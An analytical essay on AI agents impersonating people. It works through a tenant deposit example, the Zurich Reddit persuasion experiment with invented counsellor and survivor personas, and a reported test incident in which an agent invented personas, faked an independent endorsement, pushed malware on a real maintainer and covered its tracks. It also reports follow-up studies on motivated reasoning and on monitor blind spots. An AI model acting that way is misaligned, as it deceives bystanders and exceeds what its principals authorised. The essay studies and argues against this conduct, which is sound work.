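An adult who opens a chatbot labelled "Saint Francis (AI)" can read the label and doesn't need protection. He can enjoy the conversation much as a visitor to a historic house enjoys the costumed guide. But after Father Justin, the developer should plan for users who sincerely ask whether the saint can hear their prayers. The chatbot should then drop the character and say plainly that it is software.

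Rituals are different again, because some of those present may take the pretence literally or not consider it a pretence at all. In some traditions, worshippers gather to hear a spirit speak through a medium. They have chosen to come, they can see who is talking, and the medium may be as convinced as they are. Even if an outsider thinks them all mistaken, nobody has tricked them. But if the medium had an earpiece and an assistant reading out facts about each visitor, she would be lying about where her knowledge came from, which anyone can investigate. An agent that writes as a dead relative, using details from its user's files, deceives people in much the same way.

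### The landlord's priest and his mother

The message in the priest's name claims that keeping the deposit is a sin and that the landlord's priest wrote the letter. No American court will rule on the first claim, and a tenant who believes it is free to tell the landlord so. The second is an ordinary matter of fact, and it is false. The landlord has no particular reason to doubt it, since priests do write to their parishioners, and it could easily change his mind about paying, so it fails both tests.

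The priest is a victim too. The landlord might wonder how the priest heard about the deposit, suspect him of gossiping, and tell him less in future. Getting the priest's permission to use his name wouldn't solve the problem if he knew nothing about the dispute, as Duval's licence shows. The priest would have to look into it and agree with what the letter says, and by then he might as well talk to the landlord himself. The tenant can ask him to do that, although the priest may want to hear the landlord's side first.

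Posing as the mother helps the tenant only if the landlord believes the message at least a little, which is deception, or is so upset by it that he pays to make it stop, which is bullying. The tenant has a better-sounding defence here, that nobody would believe the message, but a landlord who doesn't believe it will delete it and probably be less willing to pay than before.

Suppose that agents send 1,000 landlords messages posing as their dead mothers, and that 950 delete them and 50 pay $1,800 each. Fooling only one landlord in twenty is a weak defense of the practice, because those 50 lose $90,000 in total and are likely to include the recently bereaved and people who already believe in messages from the dead. Runner selected victims in the same way, by sending the next letter only to people who had replied. Agents that copied each mother's voice from an old voicemail would probably fool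 more than 50.

Belief also comes in degrees. A landlord may be fairly sure that his dead mother didn't write to him and still lie awake wondering whether she knows about the deposit. So the agent should ask whether the message would still persuade him if he were certain it was a trick, not just whether he would say he believed it. An Elvis impersonator is just as entertaining to an audience who know he isn't Elvis, but a message from a dead mother has no advantage over an honest letter once the landlord is certain she didn't write it.

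The tenant can still mention the landlord's mother. If she used to run the building and always returned deposits within a week, the tenant can say so under their own name and let the landlord consider what she would have done.

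## AI accounts that claimed to be counsellors in an online debate forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on Reddit to measure how well AI can change people's minds in an ordinary setting. The people did not know that they were talking to software or taking part in an experiment. Some of the accounts claimed to be victims of sexual abuse, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The design makes it impossible to tell whether these poses had any effect, so the experiment is not a test of the deposit agent's poses.

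### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly four million users. People post their opinions, others try to talk them out of them, and a poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes a largely automated process. One model filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post. In the *personalised* condition, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the *community-aligned* condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had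 earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and the winning reply usually appeared on the forum about 15 minutes after the post.

The draft covers 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped those that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
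|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Excluding more than half of the posts could have inflated the AI accounts' success rate, if people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post. The accounts earned around 70 deltas, assuming the three conditions were about equal in size. Even if the missing posts would have added no more deltas, that is 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, still more than twice the human rate.

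The final number of comments was higher than the number in the draft, because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running. The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments, and they put the total at about 1,700, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

### Invented lives

The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on April 26, 2025. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists some of the identities the accounts had claimed, including a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that another account wrote, "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand"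 how pitting men against women hurts vulnerable people.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to classify the 1,532 archived comments. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity in the first person, such as a job, an ethnic group or a past experience. Claims to formal credentials or professional expertise, such as a counsellor's, were unusual, appearing in only 59 comments (3.9%). Claims of personal experience were far more common, at 65%, and 75% of the comments cited outside sources.

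The study's instructions permitted these inventions. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the planning documents that barred the model from "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona" and share details of its past.

This distinction fails when applied to an actual comment. In Willison's example, an account supported its argument about immigration by describing a Hispanic wife and her family, nearly all of whom wanted tight border control. A reader would take this as evidence of what some immigrants think, but these people never existed. A personal story, unlike a quotation from the housing code, is useful as evidence only if someone lived it.

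One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against impersonating people in a misleading way (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The fake counsellor clearly did, since a counsellor has a professional role. Being an abuse survivor is not an office or qualification, so falsely claiming to be one is not impersonation in the narrow sense used for the deposit agent, but it is still a lie that readers would find hard to question politely.

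The readers don't seem to have been on their guard, even if, as a defender could say, nobody should trust a stranger's life story on a pseudonymous forum. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Within two weeks, however, Reddit's own systems had hidden the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts from other users.

### Why nobody knows what the fake identities added

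The three conditions differed in the information the models had about the poster and in how the models had been trained. None varied whether the models could invent identities. The archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment, so outsiders can't reconstruct much of the experiment.

Simply comparing the deltas for comments with and without a claimed identity would be misleading, because the models chose when to claim one. A model is more likely to pose as a counsellor in a thread about abuse than in one about Costco's roast chicken. People who post about abuse may also be easier or harder to persuade, whether or not a commenter claims to be a counsellor.

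The comparison with human users has the same weakness. Two days after his first post, Willison pointed out that the result might only show that debaters who can make up their past beat debaters who tell the truth, whether they are people or machines.

The study was also too small to show reliably whether claiming a credential made comments more persuasive. If the claim raised the chance of a delta from 17% to 22%, a study would need roughly 1,000 comments with the claim and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Zurich draft analysed 478 comments in all, and the whole archive has 59 that claimed credentials.

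### Experiments that vary the facts or the label

Other experiments suggest that AI can persuade people without a false identity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more of these claims. Personalisation had only a small effect, which fits the Zurich result of 18% with personal details and 17% without. A checkable claim may still be false, so these results don't show that honest arguments are more persuasive.

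Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the most effective prompt from that research, which told the model to argue with facts and evidence and hide its aim. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with the chatbot, which was presented as outreach from a campaign. With no label, it moved people 12.6 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. About 98% of them said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so it evidently did not need to pass as human to persuade people. The 12.6-point shift is not typical, because the researchers had picked policies on which people were fairly easy to persuade.

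It is less clear whether passing for human makes an AI more persuasive. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with an AI model. The conversations reduced belief about equally well whether or not people thought they were talking to a human.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their 554 participants all held a conspiracy belief about COVID-19. Some debated it with a chatbot labelled as AI, and others with the same chatbot posing as a person, with typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the belief fell by about 7 percentage points when the chatbot was labelled as AI and 13 when it posed as a person. Participants also rated the supposed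 human as more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when the subject is their own health, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier study. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The people left in that group may have been more trusting than average, which would exaggerate the benefit of the lie.

The same experiment comes closest to testing the effect of claiming to be a counsellor. The fake human was presented as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the choice of role made no detectable difference. That is weak evidence that a title adds little once people believe they are talking to a person. But only about 180 people were split between the three roles, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and none of the roles has the authority of a qualified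 trauma counsellor.

An AI that claims to be a human counsellor tells two separate lies, one about being human and one about its profession. It can persuade people without claiming to be human, but that claim may sometimes nearly double its persuasive effect. Researchers have hardly tested properly whether claiming to be a counsellor makes it more persuasive. An experiment could find out by sending the same argument in four versions, from a human or an AI, with or without the professional title.

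Even that would be limited evidence for the tenant, because people on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to change their minds and the landlord has not. None of these experiments involved a title that carries a threat, such as housing inspector, or a request to hand over $1,800.

### Would disclosure have spoiled the study?

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent because people who know about a persuasion attempt behave differently from people who face a real manipulator. They wrote that earlier experiments had used paid volunteers in artificial settings and that "an unaware setting was necessary." They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

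This point has some merit, because a scientist who wants to know whether secret bots can sway a forum learns little if the forum expects them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. But old discussions can't show how a poster would have responded to a new argument, so this reply is incomplete.

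Later studies set a better example. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. They told everyone the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent, though the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People can agree to have information withheld from them without knowing exactly what it is.

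Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The participants answered regular surveys, so they knew they were in a study, but the persuasion was hidden. It moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

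The effect was tiny partly because 40% of the participants assigned to the secret persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The result is a reason not to read too much into the Zurich figures, since most people rarely invite others to refute them. The study doesn't fully replace the Zurich experiment, because its participants were paid and knew they were using AI. Some of the realism the Zurich researchers wanted probably requires unsuspecting forum users.

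The remaining question is whether the study's realism justified the deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but that informed consent "underpins respect for persons". She also stressed that researchers should talk to the communities involved beforehand. The moderators had worked with other researchers before. They said they would have turned this study down, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

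Even if secrecy was justified, it only excuses hiding that the accounts were AI. The researchers didn't need to invent a counsellor or a survivor, because they could have told the models to argue from evidence and never describe a personal past. If they wanted to know how well a manipulator with invented identities would do, they needed comments without those identities for comparison. The invented identities therefore made the study worse as science and harder to defend.

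The University of Zurich's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that this advice was not legally binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the value-based arguments in the reviewed plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

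In the prompt for profiling users, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was presumably to stop the model from objecting. An AI agent whose user says "my landlord knows this is a joke" is in the same position, since it usually cannot ask the landlord.

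The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first defended the project's "important insights" and called the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. They later offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

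The university seems to have considered only harm to individual posters when it judged the risks minimal. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Real survivors and counsellors are also harmed if readers start to suspect that stories like theirs are fake.

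### Laws that make an AI announce itself

Some laws now address AI that pretends to be human. California's bot law, SB 1001, covers only attempts to influence sales or votes, so it would not apply to most arguments on r/ChangeMyView.

The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, more than a year after the Zurich experiment ended. An agent that phones landlords also interacts directly with people, so a company offering one in Europe should assume that the agent has to say it is AI.

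The landlord can know that a caller is an AI without knowing who sent it. An agent could open with "This is an AI assistant calling for the city housing department about an unpaid deposit." This satisfies the demand for AI disclosure, but the agent is lying about whom it represents, and that lie is what frightens him. He has little reason to doubt it, because a busy city office might well use an AI caller. The disclosure could even make the lie more believable, since it explains any odd pauses that would have exposed an AI posing as a human inspector.

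The FTC's impersonation rule and California's law on medical titles cover parts of this gap, but someone who falsely claims to be a former tenant isn't posing as an official or a professional. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that the AI Act also bans some purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions. It is hard to say whether one false sentence in a phone call would qualify.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a fuller kind of disclosure. People who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated shifted their views by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points for those who saw no label. The small difference is unsurprising, because nearly everyone had already guessed that they were reading AI-generated content. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it was supposed to hide its aim. Their views shifted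 by only 6.3 points.

An honest deposit letter wouldn't necessarily lose half its force in the same way. Most people would be put off to read that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose, whereas a letter asking for $1,800 states its purpose in the first line. The landlord can't work out for himself whom the agent represents, so it helps to tell him that the sender is an AI writing only for Alex Moreno, the tenant in the example letter. But this kind of disclosure depends on the sender's honesty, since an agent willing to invent a housing department could also lie about whom it represents.

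### Several former tenants

The deposit agent could use the Zurich method by writing to the landlord as several former tenants with the same complaint.

To see how much the number matters, suppose that the landlord owns several buildings and leaves the deposits to a manager. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager regularly keeps money he shouldn't. Suppose also that a complaint is twice as likely to arrive if the manager does this as if he doesn't. Each independent complaint should then double the odds:

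| Complaints the landlord treats as independent | Odds that the manager is at fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Five | 32 to 4 | 89% |

If Alex's complaint is real and the agent made up the other four, the landlord should be 33% confident, but the five letters make him 89% confident. He might sack the manager, or pay Alex without looking at the photographs of the kitchen. This can work even if every letter is plausible, because the lie is mainly that five people wrote them.

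Jaidka and Ahmed warn about this sort of "artificial consensus", but the Zurich experiment can't show how well it works, because its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and the accounts hardly ever appeared in the same one. An AI agent has since used this method, inventing people to get its code approved.

The letters fail both the belief test and the decision test when the landlord has too many tenants to remember. A landlord with two flats, though, will check his records, find that he never rented to four of the five people, and probably stop believing Alex too. If the case reaches small claims court, he can show the judge the fake letters. The agent could avoid this by signing with the names of real former tenants, but then it would be impersonating particular people, who may have got their deposits back or still need a reference from him.

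Adding "written by an AI assistant" to each letter wouldn't fix this. Sending one letter from "an AI assistant representing five former tenants" wouldn't either, if the agent represents only Alex. In both cases, the agent would accurately disclose that it is an AI but would still be inventing witnesses.

Alex's former neighbours may be real witnesses, however. The agent can ask Alex for their names, write to them openly on Alex's behalf, and ask what happened to their deposits. It can help any who want to complain draft a letter about their own experience, which they should read and approve before it is sent. The letters may sound alike, so each should mention that the same AI assistant helped write it. The landlord should get one letter from each person with a complaint, so if only one neighbour joins Alex, there should be two.

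## The agent that invented people to get its code approved

In July 2026 an AI agent taking a hacking test invented several people and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer had nothing to do with the test, and nobody had told the agent to pretend to be anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the test and made the episode public on August 4 in its *Incident Report*.

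### A second opinion from the same agent

Each agent in the test had to find a protected piece of data on a small simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, got stuck and looked for another way in. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code, and chose a project it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. Outsiders can suggest changes to such a project, but a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, opened an account and suggested a change with malware hidden in it.

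It also emailed both maintainers under invented personas. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it from its main account. It then used a second account, posing as another human user, to say it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and replied from the main account to thank it for "the independent verification". According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in the institute's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

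The cybersecurity news site The Record reports in *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* that the agent also rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed the malware had got in by accident. UK AISI adds that the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

None of this worked. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment built for handling malware, and a maintainer refused the change. The institute has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

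### Agreement more than authority

The technical report, as Willison quotes it, describes the second account as "masquerading as another human user endorsing" the change. Being a user is not an office or a qualification, so the agent wasn't claiming authority. The published summaries call the email senders fabricated personas and don't mention titles for them either. The agent was mostly faking agreement, like a deposit agent that writes as several former tenants.

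The maintainers had a warning from one stranger and a denial from the account he was accusing. Most people would discount that denial. The second account was useful because it looked like someone with nothing at stake siding with the accused, which can make the warning seem like one opinion among several. The second account fails both the belief test and the decision test, because a maintainer could easily have believed that it belonged to a separate person, and it was meant to change his decision.

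One of the agent's messages did imply approval from someone with authority. It was a fake automated notice saying that the change had been approved and was waiting to go in. The agent left it for other AI agents to read. An agent trying to get a deposit back could do much the same by telling the landlord's AI assistant that the manager had already agreed to the refund.

### How often it happened

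The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the number of Mythos 5 runs in which something went wrong.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
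| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but this is not the rate at which it invents people. The 19 actions include several kinds of misconduct, and most came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages inviting others to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

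### Why nobody had forbidden it

UK AISI thinks the agent lied because lying looked like a way to finish the task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs the instructions contained a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions ruled out the intended route, making it very difficult or even impossible to solve the problem within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

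The institute had also given the agents open internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody was watching the runs live. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The institute says it had not been clear until then that models trained to behave as intended needed that instruction.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers who read the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warned that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several companies keep using methods nobody authorised, even though their makers have every incentive to prevent it.

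Mitchell's point is strong here, because the agent was asked to hack and hacking normally involves tricking people. The point is less reassuring about agents in general. A request to recover a deposit doesn't mention deception, but getting money back normally involves putting pressure on the landlord, and an agent could go from that to using a false name.

OpenAI's only comment in the article was that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". The institute agrees that it saw only a few events in an unusual setting, and it knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But the missing filters might have caught the malware more easily than the fake reviewer, because a polite comment from an invented person doesn't look like a cyberattack. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an agent that pressured a maintainer outside any test, though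 without inventing anyone. After he rejected its code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

In August the institute couldn't say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues followed this up for the institute by replaying the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

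A long-running agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another AI system faking the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

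With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still proceeded with the attack or prepared one in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban might have worked better in the user's instructions than in the model's summary.

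When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he was simulated. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument it gave for this claim. The most common relied on a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do. In another, the model reasoned in a circle that a proper test would never allow an attack on a bystander, so the maintainer couldn't be one. All of them led to the conclusion that would let the model carry on, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". They caution that their evidence consists largely of the model's own reasoning and answers, which they can't check.

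So the fake reviewer was more than an honest mistake about who was real, but the model's answers and behaviour were too inconsistent to say simply that it knew the truth and lied. The deception was easy to recognise. The Record reports that a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to continue because the plan involved social engineering, meaning tricking people into helping an attacker.

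Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
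| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures can understate how often a model pretended to be someone else. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of its runs but created a fake identity in 27%. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, so the result might have been different with an easier target.

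Anthropic's newer models did much better, and Constantin reports that they were also much less likely to begin the attack in Anthropic's own replays. But they suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

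Anthropic has called the original incident "a serious failure of alignment". The institute has also given the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on them.

### Acting for somebody who set only the goal

The agent's principal was the institute, which had asked it to find the protected data. The invented reviewer worked for the institute only in a loose sense, in that getting the code approved was meant as a step towards that data. If "on the user's behalf" covered anything that might advance the user's goal, it would also cover burgling the landlord's office. The legal definition of agency requires the agent to act subject to the principal's control, and the institute didn't know the reviewer existed until its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system.

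A better question is whether the user would have agreed if the agent had asked first. The institute would certainly have refused. It wanted to learn whether models could break into a simulated network, and tricking a bystander wouldn't have helped it find out. Alex, the tenant, wants the $1,800 but probably also wants a good reference and a case that will stand up in small claims court. Alex didn't mention these because a sensible human helper would assume them.

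Some users would say yes to the fake reviewer, of course, but the maintainer still wouldn't have agreed to anything. An agent that invents people without asking wrongs the stranger and also takes a risk in its user's name that the user never chose. (Who must pay for it is as unsettled as it was with the fake housing official.)

### What a default would have to say

Users are unlikely to write the necessary instruction themselves. The institute studies dangerous AI behaviour for a living, and it didn't think to forbid fake reviewers. A tenant who remembers to forbid fake lawyers may get fake neighbours instead. The company that supplies the agent should therefore set the rule as a default, which OpenAI's requirement of explicit authorisation for deception partly does. For the deposit agent, it could read:

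> Write to other people only as this user's AI assistant, under one name and from one account. Never invent anyone to agree with you or vouch for what you say. Treat everyone you contact as a real person, even if you suspect they aren't. If you can't finish the task this way, stop and tell the user why. If somebody challenges a message you sent, answer truthfully, keep the original and tell the user.

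Mythos 5 could have gotten around a shorter rule, such as "Do not deceive real people", because it argued that the maintainer wasn't real. A security firm that tests a client's staff with fake emails would need an exception, but that exception should depend on the client's consent and a list of targets, not on the model's guess about whether the people are real.

The agent also needs to know that it may report failure. Some of the institute's agents had instructions that left them no proper way to succeed, and they hadn't been told that they could honestly report failing. If the landlord has ignored two letters, the deposit agent can say so and suggest small claims court. The last sentence of the default is there because the institute's agent told more lies after somebody caught it than before.

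Written rules won't be enough on their own, since three runs went ahead despite the instruction DO NOT ATTACK. The software that sends the deposit agent's messages could fill in the sender's name and give the model no way to open new accounts. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has made similar changes, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

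Monitors that rely on a model's explanations can miss this sort of conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a different incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. It is safer to check what the agent sends. If an agent controls two accounts and uses one to thank the other for its independent opinion, a monitor can flag that without knowing the agent's reasons.

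## Agents that bargain for a user

Most people tolerate some deception in bargaining, so it is a good setting for finding out where that tolerance ends. Lawyers have had to put their limits in writing because they negotiate for other people every day.

### The rule for lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, on which most US states base their own. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer representing a client to knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person". According to an official comment on the rule, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, by the conventions of negotiation.

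The ABA's ethics committee explained the distinction in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), which the ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* summarises. A lawyer may keep the client's lowest acceptable figure secret, play down the client's willingness to compromise, and exaggerate the strength of the case. The committee called such remarks "posturing" or "puffing", and reasoned that the other side would not normally be justified in relying on them. But a company's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost an extra $100 per employee when the real figure is $20.

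The State Bar of California's draft *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0007* (2014) works through a car accident case. The injured woman would accept $175,000, but her lawyer may say she will "never settle for less than $375,000", because that is permissible puffery. The same lawyer may not invent an eyewitness, or say that she used to earn $75,000 a year when she earned $50,000. The other driver's lawyer may not describe a $500,000 insurance policy as a $50,000 one.

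The lawyer overstated her minimum by $200,000 and her salary by only $25,000 a year, so the size of the lie doesn't decide the matter. The ABA's committee asked whether the hearer would reasonably take the statement as fact or as "merely an expression of the speaker's state of mind", according to the Eastern District of New York's training pack for lawyers, *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018). This is close to the belief test. Experienced negotiators believe each other about salaries and insurance, but not about their stated minimums.

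Even bluffing about the minimum a party would accept is controversial. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* forbids any knowingly false statement of fact, whether or not the fact is "material". *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, points out that the ABA's comment covers only what is "ordinarily" so. Another Indisputably post, *One’s Bottom Line*, notes that the ABA's committee has written that a party's actual bottom line "is a material fact", although 62% of respondents in a survey the post describes thought otherwise.

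In *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, Dolak lists four reasons people have given for tolerating a lawyer's bluff about the least a client will accept. The first is that the bluff concerns the client's intentions, not a fact. The second is that the client's minimum shifts anyway, depending on what the other side seems willing to pay. The third is that a ban would be unworkable. The fourth is that such lies are hard to detect, so a ban would handicap only the lawyers who obeyed it.

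The second and fourth reasons are weaker for an AI agent. A person's minimum may be vague, but users often type an exact figure into the agent's instructions. If the service keeps those instructions and the agent's messages, anyone who later obtains both can see that the agent lied. People also may not expect software to bluff. A landlord who would doubt a figure from Alex might take it literally from an AI assistant, as he would the price on a parking machine.

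The agent can avoid the problem by keeping the minimum secret without stating a false one. One of Dolak's critics thinks lawyers should do the same, and answer any question about the client's number by saying it is confidential.

### From a secret minimum to a false official

Rule 4.1 binds only lawyers, so it does not apply to Alex or the agent. But it shows how a profession that represents other people has limited what its members may do out of loyalty to clients, and invented figures can show how it would apply to the deposit.

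Suppose the landlord says that Alex scorched a worktop. Both sides think Alex has a 70% chance of winning the full $1,800 in small claims court and will otherwise get nothing. A hearing would cost Alex $160 in fees and lost time, and the landlord $200. On average, going to court would be worth

0.7 × $1,800 − $160 = $1,100 to Alex,

and would cost the landlord

0.7 × $1,800 + $200 = $1,460.

Both would prefer any settlement between those two sums to a hearing. Alex's true minimum is therefore $1,100, which the agent knows.

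| What the agent tells the landlord | The truth | Could a lawyer say it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss what Alex would accept." | Alex would accept $1,100 | Yes |
| "Alex doesn't want to settle for less than $1,400." | Alex would accept $1,100 | Usually |
| "This offer ends on Friday." | Alex would still accept it on Monday | Doubtful |
| "The court stops taking these claims on Friday." | It doesn't | No |
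| "A claims firm has offered Alex $1,400 for this claim." | There is no such firm | No |
| "My supervisor has rejected anything under $1,400." | There is no supervisor | No |
| "I'm writing for the city housing department." | Alex sent the agent | No |

*False deadlines* can be about Alex's offer or a court's rules. "This offer ends on Friday" describes Alex's intentions, so it is similar to the bluff about the minimum, and Alex can make it true by deciding to withdraw the offer then. Still, the State Bar of California's nonbinding civility guidelines advise lawyers against setting arbitrary deadlines. A false court deadline is worse because it misstates the law. The landlord can't treat it as Alex's opening position, since Alex doesn't control when the court accepts claims.

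An *invented rival offer* is a claim about an event, not about Alex's own thoughts. Dolak writes that a lawyer may not misrepresent the size of another offer, or its existence if that is material, and that doing so could make both lawyer and client liable for fraud. Custom gives ordinary people more latitude. ABA Journal describes a man selling an old car who turns down $1,000 and claims that somebody else has offered more, and calls this an expected part of horse trading.

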